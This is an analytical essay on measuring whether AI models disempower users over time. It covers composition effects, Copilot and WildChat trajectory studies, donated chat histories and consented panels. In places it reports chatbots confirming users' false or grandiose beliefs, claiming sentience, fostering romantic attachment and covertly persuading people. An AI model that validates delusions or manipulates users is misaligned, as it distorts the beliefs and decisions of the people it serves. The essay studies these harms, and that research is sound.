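Some threads are long enough that the study could also examine change within a conversation. Reality distortion potential mostly escalated. Users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, it did, and they built on the answer, so the belief grew to cover more people and events or moved further from reality. Value judgment distortion potential mostly stayed level, as users sought repeated moral verdicts about the same situation. Action distortion potential also mostly stayed level, as users returned for instructions at each new decision, but it escalated in a substantial number of conversations.

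The method behind these findings is fairly coarse. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled descriptions of clusters, not individual conversations, and the researchers weighted each label by the size of the cluster. They had 132 descriptions for 7,200 conversations with reality distortion potential, 141 for 7,883 with value judgment distortion potential, and 235 for 13,172 with action distortion potential. A cluster labeled as escalating may well contain some conversations that didn't escalate. The labels also describe only what happened in the text, and a user can play along with an idea without coming to believe it.

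If the same tendencies hold between conversations, researchers would need different measures for beliefs and for decisions. Distorted beliefs would show up as an upward trend from one chat to the next. A user like Nora, who delegates decisions at a steady level, would show no such trend, so researchers would need to measure how much she delegates in total and how widely.

A new chat could interrupt the cycle in which an AI's agreement strengthens a user's belief, because an assistant with no memory of the user meets the claim for the first time and might question it. But the user can also mistake a new chat for a second opinion. Some users who believed they had a special cosmic role treated each agreement from an AI as independent confirmation, and often cited what other AI systems had told them. Rating each conversation separately would count these agreements but not show that they had reinforced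 one another.

### When repeated use is not a harm

A measure that only counted repetition would treat many people as victims even though they are glad to rely on an assistant. Sharma and colleagues instead count deference as disempowering only if it distorts the person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They point out that children rightly defer to their parents and that some adults choose relationships in which another person decides. They apply the same test to changes in behavior, which most technology is meant to cause, and to most loss of skill. Anthropic adds that users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and that Claude complied rather than steering them in a particular direction.

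Psychologists have raised a related objection to the words "attachment" and "addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. In psychology, attachment means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm.

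This is an absence of proof, and the studies behind it are few and mixed. The review covers literature only up to 2025, includes physical robots as well as chatbots, and isn't exhaustive, partly because the records of its original search were lost. Yan (2026) reached a similar view of the wider literature in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rating the evidence from 16 of 22 empirical records as weaker and from the other six as only moderate. Newer work may change this assessment. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a conference paper on people whose chatbot use has become addictive enough to affect their daily lives.

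The review doesn't contradict the disempowerment study, which uses "attachment" only to mean a strong emotional bond. Addiction and disempowerment can also occur separately. One piece of bad advice can be enough to disempower someone, and a person with a compulsive habit may still see their situation accurately.

The objection does apply to measures based on amount of use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages emotions. Questionnaires can also classify so many users as dependent that the label helps little in identifying who is being harmed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence.

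Repetition still matters if seemingly innocuous instances compound, as Sharma and colleagues argue. Suppose the partner in the forty chats was never manipulative. The person sends several cold messages that the assistant wrote, and the partner becomes defensive and then hostile. By the thirty-first chat, the person accurately describes the partner as hostile, and the assistant gives sound advice about finding an apartment. A rater would see no distortion in that conversation, although earlier ones helped create the situation. This argument is so far theoretical. Benefits could also compound, if early good advice leaves someone better placed for the next decision.

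To avoid counting reliance that people endorse, a trajectory measure also needs evidence of harm and of what the person wants. The harm might be a belief that proved false, an action the person regrets, or friends they no longer see. The criteria for problematic use help because they describe sequences. Continued use despite harm, for example, means that the person kept using the AI after the harm began. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes looking at whether a person can adapt when a relationship with an AI changes, since a strong bond may support someone's life. Nobody has yet shown that this predicts harm better than existing measures. Distress after a loss may also be ordinary grief. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* cites a small Norwegian study that describes such grief among Replika users whose chatbots changed after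 updates or glitches.

It is also hard to establish what people want. Claude users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, so approval in the moment isn't the same as endorsement. Later approval can also mislead, because users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated those conversations favorably.

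The best safeguard is probably to ask people at the start which decisions they want to keep for themselves, and to ask again later, outside the chat. If Nora says both times that she is happy to be rid of small choices, her thirty delegations are a convenience. Pete might have said at the start that he wanted to write his own vows, then found at the wedding that, after a few dozen small suggestions, very little of them was in his own words.

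## Telling change in people from change in who is using the assistant

Asking Nora and Pete the same questions twice would measure within-person change, or change in the same individual over time. Most published trends come from comparing the people who used an assistant in one month with those who used it in another. An average can then rise or fall because the mix of users changed, even if no individual did. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

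For example, a hypothetical assistant has 1,000 users in January, and a rater marks 2% of each person's conversations as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Over the next three months new people join, and 6% of their conversations get that rating. Everyone has the same number of conversations, and no one's rate changes.

| Month | Users from January, at 2% | Users who joined later, at 6% | Average rate |
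|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 0 | 2.0% |
| February | 1,000 | 200 | 2.7% |
| March | 1,000 | 500 | 3.3% |
| April | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.0% |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the assistant had made people twice as deferential in three months.

An average can move in the opposite direction from the people in it. On Reddit, the average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014. But Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found that people who joined in 2008 were writing comments 16% longer by the end of that period. Groups that joined later also wrote longer comments over time, in some cases after an initial dip. The average fell because newer members, who greatly outnumbered earlier ones, wrote shorter comments.

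### Splitting a change into three parts

Economists have a similar problem with productivity, which can rise because firms improve or because weak firms close and better ones open. Melitz and Polanec (2014), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, give a formula that separates these causes, and it works equally well for users:

change in average = (S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + x(S₁ − X₁)

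S₁ and S₂ are the average rates in the earlier and later periods among people present in both. E₂ is the rate among newcomers, who make up a share *e* of the later period. X₁ is the rate among people who leave, who made up a share *x* of the earlier period. In the table, newcomers account for the whole rise between January and April, which is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2 percentage points. The average rate among people present in both months doesn't change, and nobody leaves.

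The same formula can show that people have changed even when the overall average has not. Suppose that in January, the 800 users who will still be there in June have an average rate of 2%, and the 200 who will have left by then have a rate of 7%. The overall average is 3%. By June the stayers' rate has risen to 3%, and 200 newcomers also have a rate of 3%, so the overall average is still 3%. The stayers contributed +1 percentage point, entry 0 and exit −1. A company that tracked only the average would see no change, although the rate among people who stayed had risen by half.

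The formula compares newcomers with stayers in the later period, and leavers with stayers in the earlier one, because nobody can observe newcomers before they arrive or leavers after they go. Older methods used a single benchmark for both. In data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that using a single benchmark could misattribute up to 10 percentage points of the 40% to 50% growth in productivity.

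Even the stayers' part isn't purely within-person change if the average is taken over conversations rather than people. Suppose two people have 20 conversations each, one with a rate of 2% and the other with 10%. Their combined rate is 6%. If the second person moves up to 60 conversations, the combined rate rises to 8%, although neither person's own rate has changed. Size-biased sampling is again the cause, this time distorting a trend. Researchers can avoid it by calculating each person's rate and then averaging across people. They also need to look at how individual changes vary, since an average change of zero could mean that no one changed or that half the users got better and half got worse.

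### People who stop using the assistant

If the person with the failing relationship stops after the fortieth chat, the record ends the same way whether life has settled down in the new apartment or the person no longer trusts the assistant because a message it drafted went badly.

People who leave can bias an average in either direction. If they leave when they are relying on the assistant most heavily, the average falls and the assistant seems to be getting safer. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) describes a similar illusion in crime statistics, where reoffending seems to decline because the people most likely to reoffend go back to prison and drop out of the group. But if people leave after they recover, those who remain are still struggling, so the average rises and the assistant seems to be getting worse.

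User departures can also make it look as if experience has changed the users who stay. On Reddit, the average number of posts per active member rose with time since joining. Barbosa and colleagues grouped members by how long they had stayed and found that those who stayed for years had posted more from the start. The average rose because less active members left early. Long-standing users of an assistant could likewise be more dependent than new ones even if nobody's dependence had grown.

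Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that more experienced Claude users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. Anthropic attributes this to habits and strategies those users have developed. That may be right, but people who got poor results from Claude early on presumably had less reason to keep using it, which could also explain some of the difference.

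It is also hard to tell when someone has stopped using the assistant. People often return after long gaps, and a person who opens a new account looks like one user leaving and another arriving. If that person's behavior changed in the meantime, the data will show a composition effect when the change was within one person.

### Twelve thousand Copilot users over six months

Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared the two kinds of change among users of the English-language version of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. Microsoft recognized users by a combination of account logins and cookies, and the researchers saw only anonymized identifiers. The data didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers excluded everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the study period and treated the rest as new.

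They then drew two samples for April to September. To measure the population trend, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day, or 175,061 in all. To measure user trajectories, they took about 250 people active on one day, about 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days. This gave them 11,905 users and all 812,650 of their conversations. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample of users would have included few heavy ones.

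A language model labeled each conversation by its purpose, its subject and whether the assistant completed the task. The researchers also measured how much people wrote. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

The population changed considerably. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Individuals changed much less. Their sentences grew 6% to 10% longer, their task completion rose by 0% to 2%, and the range of purposes and subjects they brought to Copilot narrowed by about 10% to 30%. Hicke and Tomlinson put the corresponding population changes at about 3 times the size of the individual ones, and the differences between activity levels at about 10 times. The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across the population, but fell over time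 among people active on 11 to 25 days.

Heavy users already wrote longer sentences and did more professional and creative work than light users near the start of their trajectories, so experience doesn't explain most of the gap between them.

To find the source of the population trend, the researchers looked at people who were active on only one to four days and grouped them by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the overall trend. These people had little time to change, so newcomers with different habits are the most likely cause.

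That comparison matters because excluding earlier users could have created a trend by itself. In early April, the remaining data covered only people in their first days with Copilot. By September, they also covered people who had started months before and were still using it, who tend to be heavier users. Comparing only light users removes most of this problem. Another problem is that users are identified by cookies, so an experienced user with a new browser may count as a newcomer. This probably doesn't explain most of the pattern, but it may somewhat exaggerate the role of new users.

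The completion result is the weakest. The two researchers labeled 300 conversations, drawn equally from the model's three labels. They agreed with each other on 62% and with the model on 52% and 39%. On a typical mix of conversations, they estimate that agreement with the model would be 72% and 81%. Many disagreements were about chats with no real task, such as one where the user only said "Hi", so the researchers treat completion mainly as a sign of whether the user asked for something concrete.

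To protect privacy, Hicke and Tomlinson published only figures that combined more than 200 users. This cutoff doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, but it makes it much harder to learn anything about one person. It also limits what such a study could report about rare harms. If 1% of the 11,905 users had become heavily dependent, that would be about 119 people. The researchers could have published the 1%, but not the average change in those 119 people's use. They also acknowledge that changes in different directions may have canceled out in the averages.

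### Early habits in WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their chats. WildChat has no user accounts, but it includes hashed internet addresses, which are codes that stay the same as long as the address does. Someone who switches from home internet to a phone network can look like two users, which cuts their trajectory short. A household that shares a connection can look like one user, so a switch between family members can be mistaken for a change in one person.

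To remove shared networks, the researchers dropped any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Some of those addresses may have belonged to individuals who used the chatbot constantly, who would be especially important to include in a study of dependence. The remaining 1.8 million addresses averaged only 1.4 conversations each.

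WildChat's users are also unusual, in that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in their tasks and subjects. Much of WildChat's traffic looks automated, with repeated templates making up 39% of the collection. Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid the worst of this. Even in that subset, light and moderate users tried a wider range of tasks over time, while Copilot users narrowed theirs.

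Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied an earlier part of WildChat, from April 2023 to May 2024, and also used anonymized addresses to identify users. They analyzed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users, each with at least four sessions. They looked only at the first prompt in each session and separated what people asked for, such as a Python program, from how they asked, such as "please" or "can you". They converted each part into an embedding and measured how far each new prompt was from the person's earlier ones.

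People kept bringing new tasks but soon settled into a few ways of asking. Among the 2,032 most regular users, a new kind of request appeared in about two of every three sessions. The number of different wordings reached only two to four within about five sessions and grew slowly after that. Shuffling the order of each person's sessions made this narrowing almost disappear, so it wasn't just a result of having more prompts to compare. Users also kept their own styles rather than converging on a common one.

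Early wording predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues describe this as priming, meaning that early choices shape later ones, but they say their data can't establish causes. Polite people may simply be polite throughout. The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that gave each person a separate baseline, but this can't fully separate habit from personality, because early politeness is also a fixed fact about each person. Under either explanation, people's wording stayed much the same.

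Some people did change after a new model arrived. Zhu and colleagues found that when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first prompts to the new model differed from their last prompts to the old one about as much as a beginner's early prompts differ from each other. People also used especially distinctive wording when they wanted emotional support, so habits formed while asking for code may be a poor guide to how someone talks to an assistant about a breakup.

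These two studies measured tasks, wording and completion, not dependence or judgment, so they don't show that disempowerment is stable within people. Someone could ask "Can you fix this message?" in both January and June, but rewrite the assistant's draft in January and send it untouched in June. The prompt and task label would be identical. The warning about averages still applies to disempowerment, since a large change can occur across a platform while most of the individuals on it barely change.

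### The rise in Claude's feedback data

The same warning applies to the rise in disempowerment potential that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The 563,612 interactions date from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month. Moderate or severe potential became more common and rose sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Among the amplifying factors, signs of vulnerability rose the most. Signs that users had acted on false beliefs reached about 1% of interactions in August and then declined somewhat.

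The researchers checked whether a change in the mix of topics could explain the rise. High-risk topics, such as relationships and mental health, did make up a growing share of the ratings, but disempowerment potential also increased within those topics, so the change in topics can't be the whole explanation. The rise could still come entirely from a change in who was using the assistant, because the people who asked about relationships in October 2025 may not be the same people who asked a year earlier.

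The people who use Claude could have changed, or the people who rate it could have. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people may submit ratings to complain about basic failures, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. This explanation fits the rise in thumbs-up ratings from 76% to 84% of the total and the fall in the share of interactions about software development. But both trends could also occur because users were more satisfied with a better model.

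Claude also changed when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, at around the time of the sharp rise. Ratings of reality distortion potential depend heavily on how the assistant replies, so a more agreeable model could raise them even if the same people typed the same words. But the increase took place over several months, and Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it. They also suggest that people may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, which would be a change within individuals but not necessarily a loss of judgment.

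Data that don't link ratings from the same person fit all of these explanations, so they can't show whether individuals became more deferential. For newcomers alone to double the average, as in the invented table, half of the raters at the end would have to be new, with three times the original rate. That seems possible over a year on a growing product, and the published figures don't rule it out.

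*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of practice habits on a skills platform, shows how linked data could help. It tracked two groups month by month around November 2022: 733 people who had joined before AI tools were widely available and 775 who had joined during the transition. Neither group moved toward the style of practice that the study associates with prompting an AI, but people who joined later already had that style when they arrived.

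Researchers could do the same for Claude by comparing people who joined before the summer of 2025 with those who joined afterward. If ratings of the established users' conversations also rose, newcomers couldn't fully explain the increase. They would still have to distinguish changes in what users wrote from changes in how Claude replied, for example by rating each side of the conversation separately.

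AI could still be responsible even if only the newcomers had high rates. *When the Scaffold Stays On* argues that AI shapes people's habits while they are still learning. Someone who defers to Claude from the first chat may have picked up the habit from another chatbot. The formula would count that person under entry, even though an assistant had changed them. To detect such cases, researchers would need people's histories with other assistants, which no single company has.

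## Chat histories donated by users

In chat-history donation, users export their past conversations and give them to researchers. Users can often get their histories from each company whose assistant they use. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT has an export feature that people outside Europe can use too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used 171,264 conversations that 613 people had exported from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

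### From export to rating

If the person with the failing relationship donated their chat history, the export would contain all forty chats, as long as they were still in the account. The person could look through the file and delete anything too private to share. Software would then remove names and contact details, and a language model would rate what was left. The researchers would keep either the text or only the model's summary of it.

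Projects differ in how they remove identifying details and in what they keep. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, removed names and contact details with a script that ran on each donor's device before the upload, and they kept the conversations. Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, let donors delete any part of their history, removed identifying details, and sent the rest to an OpenAI model under an agreement that OpenAI would not store it. They kept only the model's analysis. Keeping only the analysis protects donors better, but if the instructions to the model turn out to be flawed, nobody can rate the conversations again.

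Some tools collect even less. Dona, which people use to donate messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, gives researchers the time and length of each message but not its text. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, point out that researchers can use such data to see the rhythm of an exchange but generally can't tell support from hostility. A study of disempowerment would need the text, or at least a model's analysis of it.

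Even a complete export needs some interpretation. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit a message or ask for a new reply. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) kept only one branch of each tree. As a result, someone who asked for new replies until the assistant agreed that their partner was manipulative could look like someone who got that answer the first time.

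### What a whole history adds

Donors wrote their chats before anyone asked to study them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, see this as an advantage over WildChat, whose users knew their conversations would be shared and may have behaved differently as a result. Donated histories also tend to be longer. Karnam and colleagues collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people active for an average of 714 days. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, a standard that only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met.

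Donated chat histories keep each person's conversations in order, so researchers can measure how that person's use changes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in four countries. For the 449 people with long enough histories, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points overall and increased for 81% of individuals. People who had started at different times changed in parallel, so the arrival of new users can't explain the increase.

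The size of the increase is much less certain. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the model's labels by hand, only 35% of the conversations labeled as expressive actually were. If that error rate stayed constant, correctly labeled conversations would account for about 5 of the 13.7 points. The researchers also can't tell whether people became more open or newer models led them to share more. The share of conversations in which people delegated a task fell by 3 points, which is mildly reassuring, but people who chatted more could still have delegated more in total.

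A full history also shows which topics a person keeps returning to. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, compared 195 donors who had at least moderate symptoms of depression with 571 who did not. Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of conversations in the first group and 3.1% in the second. Among people with at least six active months, those with more symptoms also had more months in which mental health was the topic of over 5% of their conversations. Each of these chats might look ordinary by itself, but someone who raises the subject month after month is in a different position from someone who had a single bad week. The study measured symptoms only once, so it can't show whether anyone got better or worse.

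That study measured depression with a questionnaire rather than inferring it from the chats. This matters because when a model infers both the cause and the harm from the same text, the link between them can simply reflect the model's own assumptions. Researchers can also link donated chats to records of what people did elsewhere. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records of paid work on Prolific, a site where people take part in online studies. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of 712,930 submissions, but 68.4% of the workers had used it at least once.

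The behavior was therefore common among people even though it was rare among submissions. Those who had done it averaged about 25 assisted submissions each. This average is the quantity *m*, which can't be calculated from a conversation rate alone. The most active 5% of these users accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions.

Surveys might have missed much of this. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. About 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, so if the donors are typical of weekly users, the true figure should be at least 43%. A version of the question that hid individual answers gave only 14%, which suggests embarrassment explains little of the gap. People may forget, or not think of a quick question to ChatGPT as help.

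### AI-Wrapped and its red flags

Fang and colleagues' website gave donors a personal report in return, in the style of Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of what each user played. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 82 US adults took part. They had held 48,495 conversations in 2025, an average of 591 each. The study reports that 60 participants (73.2%) received a red flag for over-reliance on AI "for emotional and professional life management".

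The figure of almost three-quarters can't be read as the prevalence of over-dependence among users, because the instructions required the model to name three red flags for every participant, with no option to report that nothing was wrong. The instructions described red flags as less positive uses of AI that "might bite them later", and called for a "witty, slightly ruthless" tone. After a year and several hundred conversations, almost anyone will have done three things that a critic could object to.

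The format explains much of the reported 73.2%. Each of the 82 people had three flags, for a total of 246. Software grouped most of them into five broad categories, the largest of which was over-reliance, with 77 flags. If all 246 flags were dealt out at random, three to a person, about 68% of people would receive at least one from that category, which is only slightly below the reported figure.

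The model also had to name three green flags for everyone, and 76.8% of participants received one for collaborative and ethical use of AI. The share who received both this flag and the over-reliance flag was 54.9%, close to the 56% expected if the two were unrelated. The over-reliance flag didn't follow the amount of use either. It went to 10 of the 16 people with more than 1,000 conversations and to 8 of the 11 with fewer than 100. These groups are tiny, and heavy use isn't the same as dependence, but a good measure of over-reliance would probably not be lower among the heaviest users.

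Anthropic later warned about this problem in its guidance for outside researchers. If a question requires Claude to find fault with every conversation, Claude will report faults, however small, and the results will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. In one harmless example from the guidance, a model that has to state each user's attitude toward running labels someone as disliking it because they asked for book recommendations. Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" option, or to use a separate classifier first to pick out the conversations that have a problem.

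Fang and colleagues can't easily apply this advice to their existing data, since they didn't keep the conversations. They would have to ask the donors to upload them again.

The report also used little of what makes a history valuable. The model received only what users wrote, with long messages cut to 400 characters, so it couldn't determine whether the assistant had agreed with a false belief or challenged it. It produced one summary of the whole year. For large histories, it first summarized successive parts of the year and then prioritized patterns that appeared in several of them, which could hide a habit that began in November. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can say little about timing. To study it, they could have asked the model when each pattern began and which conversations showed it.

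Donors called their reports accurate and said they felt "seen". This only weakly supports the flags, because people also tend to recognize themselves in horoscopes.

### Histories of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied a much more serious kind of harm. From September 2025 to January 2026, they invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to fill in a survey and upload their chats. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. Journalists referred some participants, and relatives provided some of the logs. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions. This left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide.

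Because the study selected people who had had delusions, it can't show how common delusions are. It also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell which features of these chats are unusual. It can show what such a user's history looks like across conversations, which no sample of separate conversations could.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. One code marks a user who treats the chatbot as a person, and another marks a chatbot that attributes cosmic importance to the user's ideas. A Gemini model scored every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, and the researchers counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the most sensitive codes. By this measure, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient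 in 21.2% of their messages.

The model marked too many messages. In a test on 560 messages, it matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, but the raters confirmed only about two-thirds of the messages it had marked. For the most serious codes, two researchers checked every marked message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 marked as expressing violent thoughts. The write-up also has some inconsistencies, such as giving the number of people who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot as all 19 in one place and 15 in another.

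Moore and colleagues then looked at which messages came before longer conversations. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may only be more common in long conversations. The analysis doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it compared messages at similar relative positions, and a message halfway through a thousand-message conversation has 500 messages after it whatever its content. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on long-term use of AI, notes more generally that chat logs are true to life but not designed to show cause and effect.

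These statistics also cover only single conversations. The model rated each message using only the previous three messages as context, and the length measure covered only the rest of the same chat. The researchers learned what happened across conversations by reading the histories.

One person asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that this had produced "emergent behavior". A rater who read only one of those conversations would see the strange opening message but not the months of work behind it. Another person started by asking for career advice, later used the chatbot to think through spiritual and romantic matters, and eventually planned a wedding with one of its characters. A third became attached to a character while writing a screenplay. The early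 chats in histories like these could easily pass for ordinary use, and probably were ordinary at the time.

Five of the 19 people donated only one conversation rather than a full history. The researchers could calculate a time span for only 11 people, and those spans ranged from just under a year to almost three years. People's longest conversations came at very different points in their histories, so conversation length alone wouldn't have shown how far a spiral had gone.

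### Who donates and what they leave out

The larger projects mostly recruited people who do paid tasks online, and several required regular use.

| Study | People | Conversations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | 202,590 | Active ChatGPT users on a paid-task site in four countries |
| Sehgal, Folk and colleagues | 766 | 187,093 | Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly |
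| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 138,231 | Prolific workers with at least 100 conversations over 90 days |
| Fang and colleagues | 82 | 48,495 | US adults who responded to social media posts |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 | 4,761 | People who reported psychological harm |

Requirements like these make sense for studying change, but they exclude most casual users. They also exclude people who quit, including anyone who closed their account because the assistant had harmed them.

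Most eligible people don't donate. The Prolific histories that Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues used came from 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified (27%). Zhao and colleagues cite a study of German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data but only a third of those managed to do so, also about 27% overall. Some donations are unusable. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, asked for at least six months of chats. Of 281 eligible people, it screened 203 for valid donations and used the histories of 22.

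Users who donate their chats can differ from those who don't in ways that matter for disempowerment. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of the companion app Character.AI who donated their chats with survey participants who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves, and tended to have lower well-being. The study adjusted its results using a statistical model of who donates, which was possible only because the non-donors had also answered the survey. The adjustment still depends on assumptions about how the two groups differ.

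Donated histories will overstate harm if unhappy people donate more readily, and understate it if people who are ashamed of how they use an assistant stay away. Both could be true, so it is hard to correct for selection even roughly. Comparisons of each donor's early and late chats are less exposed to this problem, because they don't require donors to resemble everyone else. But people whose use has changed a lot may be unusually willing or unwilling to share their histories.

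Donors can also edit their histories. In AI-Wrapped they could delete anything, and even a few deletions could ruin a study of rare harms. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found on Claude, a collection of 48,495 conversations would include only about 37 with severe reality distortion potential. Donors could delete all of them and still share 99.9% of their chats. The person in the running example might delete only the few chats in which the assistant drafted messages to the partner. The remaining chats would show someone who wondered about a relationship and later looked for an apartment.

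Researchers therefore can't tell from a gap in a history whether the donor stopped using the assistant, deleted the chats, or used a different assistant. Of the 408 people whose histories Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues analyzed, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. Donors could at least report how many conversations they had deleted and from which months, without revealing what was in them.

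Some participants in AI-Wrapped worried about being judged, even though the researchers removed identifying details and kept no text. These protections mostly reduce the risk that a stranger will find out whose chats they are, but a model still reads a year of someone's private messages and judges their character. The researchers kept that judgment, which may well be what people most wanted to hide. A plainer report with no "roast" might have helped. People who worried more than these participants probably didn't take part.

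### People who never agreed to take part

Conversations about relationships contain information about people other than the donor. The forty chats include the partner's text messages, habits and perhaps medical history, all described by someone who was angry with them. The partner didn't agree to the donation and can't review the file. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers must limit what they expose about others, even though donors have a right to their own archives.

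*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of donated ChatGPT histories, uses the idea of contextual integrity to describe the problem. This idea holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. The partner may have accepted that the person would ask a friend, or even a chatbot, for advice, but that acceptance doesn't extend to a research archive.

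Removing names gives limited protection, because a description such as "my husband, who coaches the school swimming team" can still identify someone. It can also make people hard to follow across chats. The software in AI-Wrapped replaced every name it detected with the same placeholder, so a model may be unable to determine whether the person who seemed manipulative in the tenth chat is the one who turned hostile in the thirty-first, or whether the donor's suspicion has spread from a partner to a sister and a colleague. Giving each person a consistent false name would solve this, but it would also link everything the donor wrote about the partner, making the partner easier to identify.

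## Panels and experiments that follow people who consent

In a consented panel, people agree in advance to let researchers follow them and measure the same things repeatedly. The main advantage over a chat history is that researchers can choose what to ask and when. If the person with the failing relationship had joined a panel before the first of the forty chats, researchers could have asked about the partner before any assistant had offered an opinion. They could then have repeated the questions each month on a page with no assistant, and learned in a later interview how life in the new apartment turned out. Randomly assigning some people to a different assistant, or to none, would also have given the researchers a comparison group over the same months.

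Four experiments since 2025 have done parts of this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of heavy voice users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that tried to befriend people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two-week break from AI described earlier.

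| Study | People | Length | What the researchers assigned at random | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | Loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence, problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | How strongly the assistant sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; memory or none | Appeal, attachment, reliance, beliefs about AI, emotional and social health |
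| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | 8 weeks | Covert persuasion, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot and one openly persuasive conversation | Attitude to an economic policy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, with a follow-up 2 weeks later | No AI for fourteen days or for one | Loneliness, well-being, time with people |

### Loneliness and dependence

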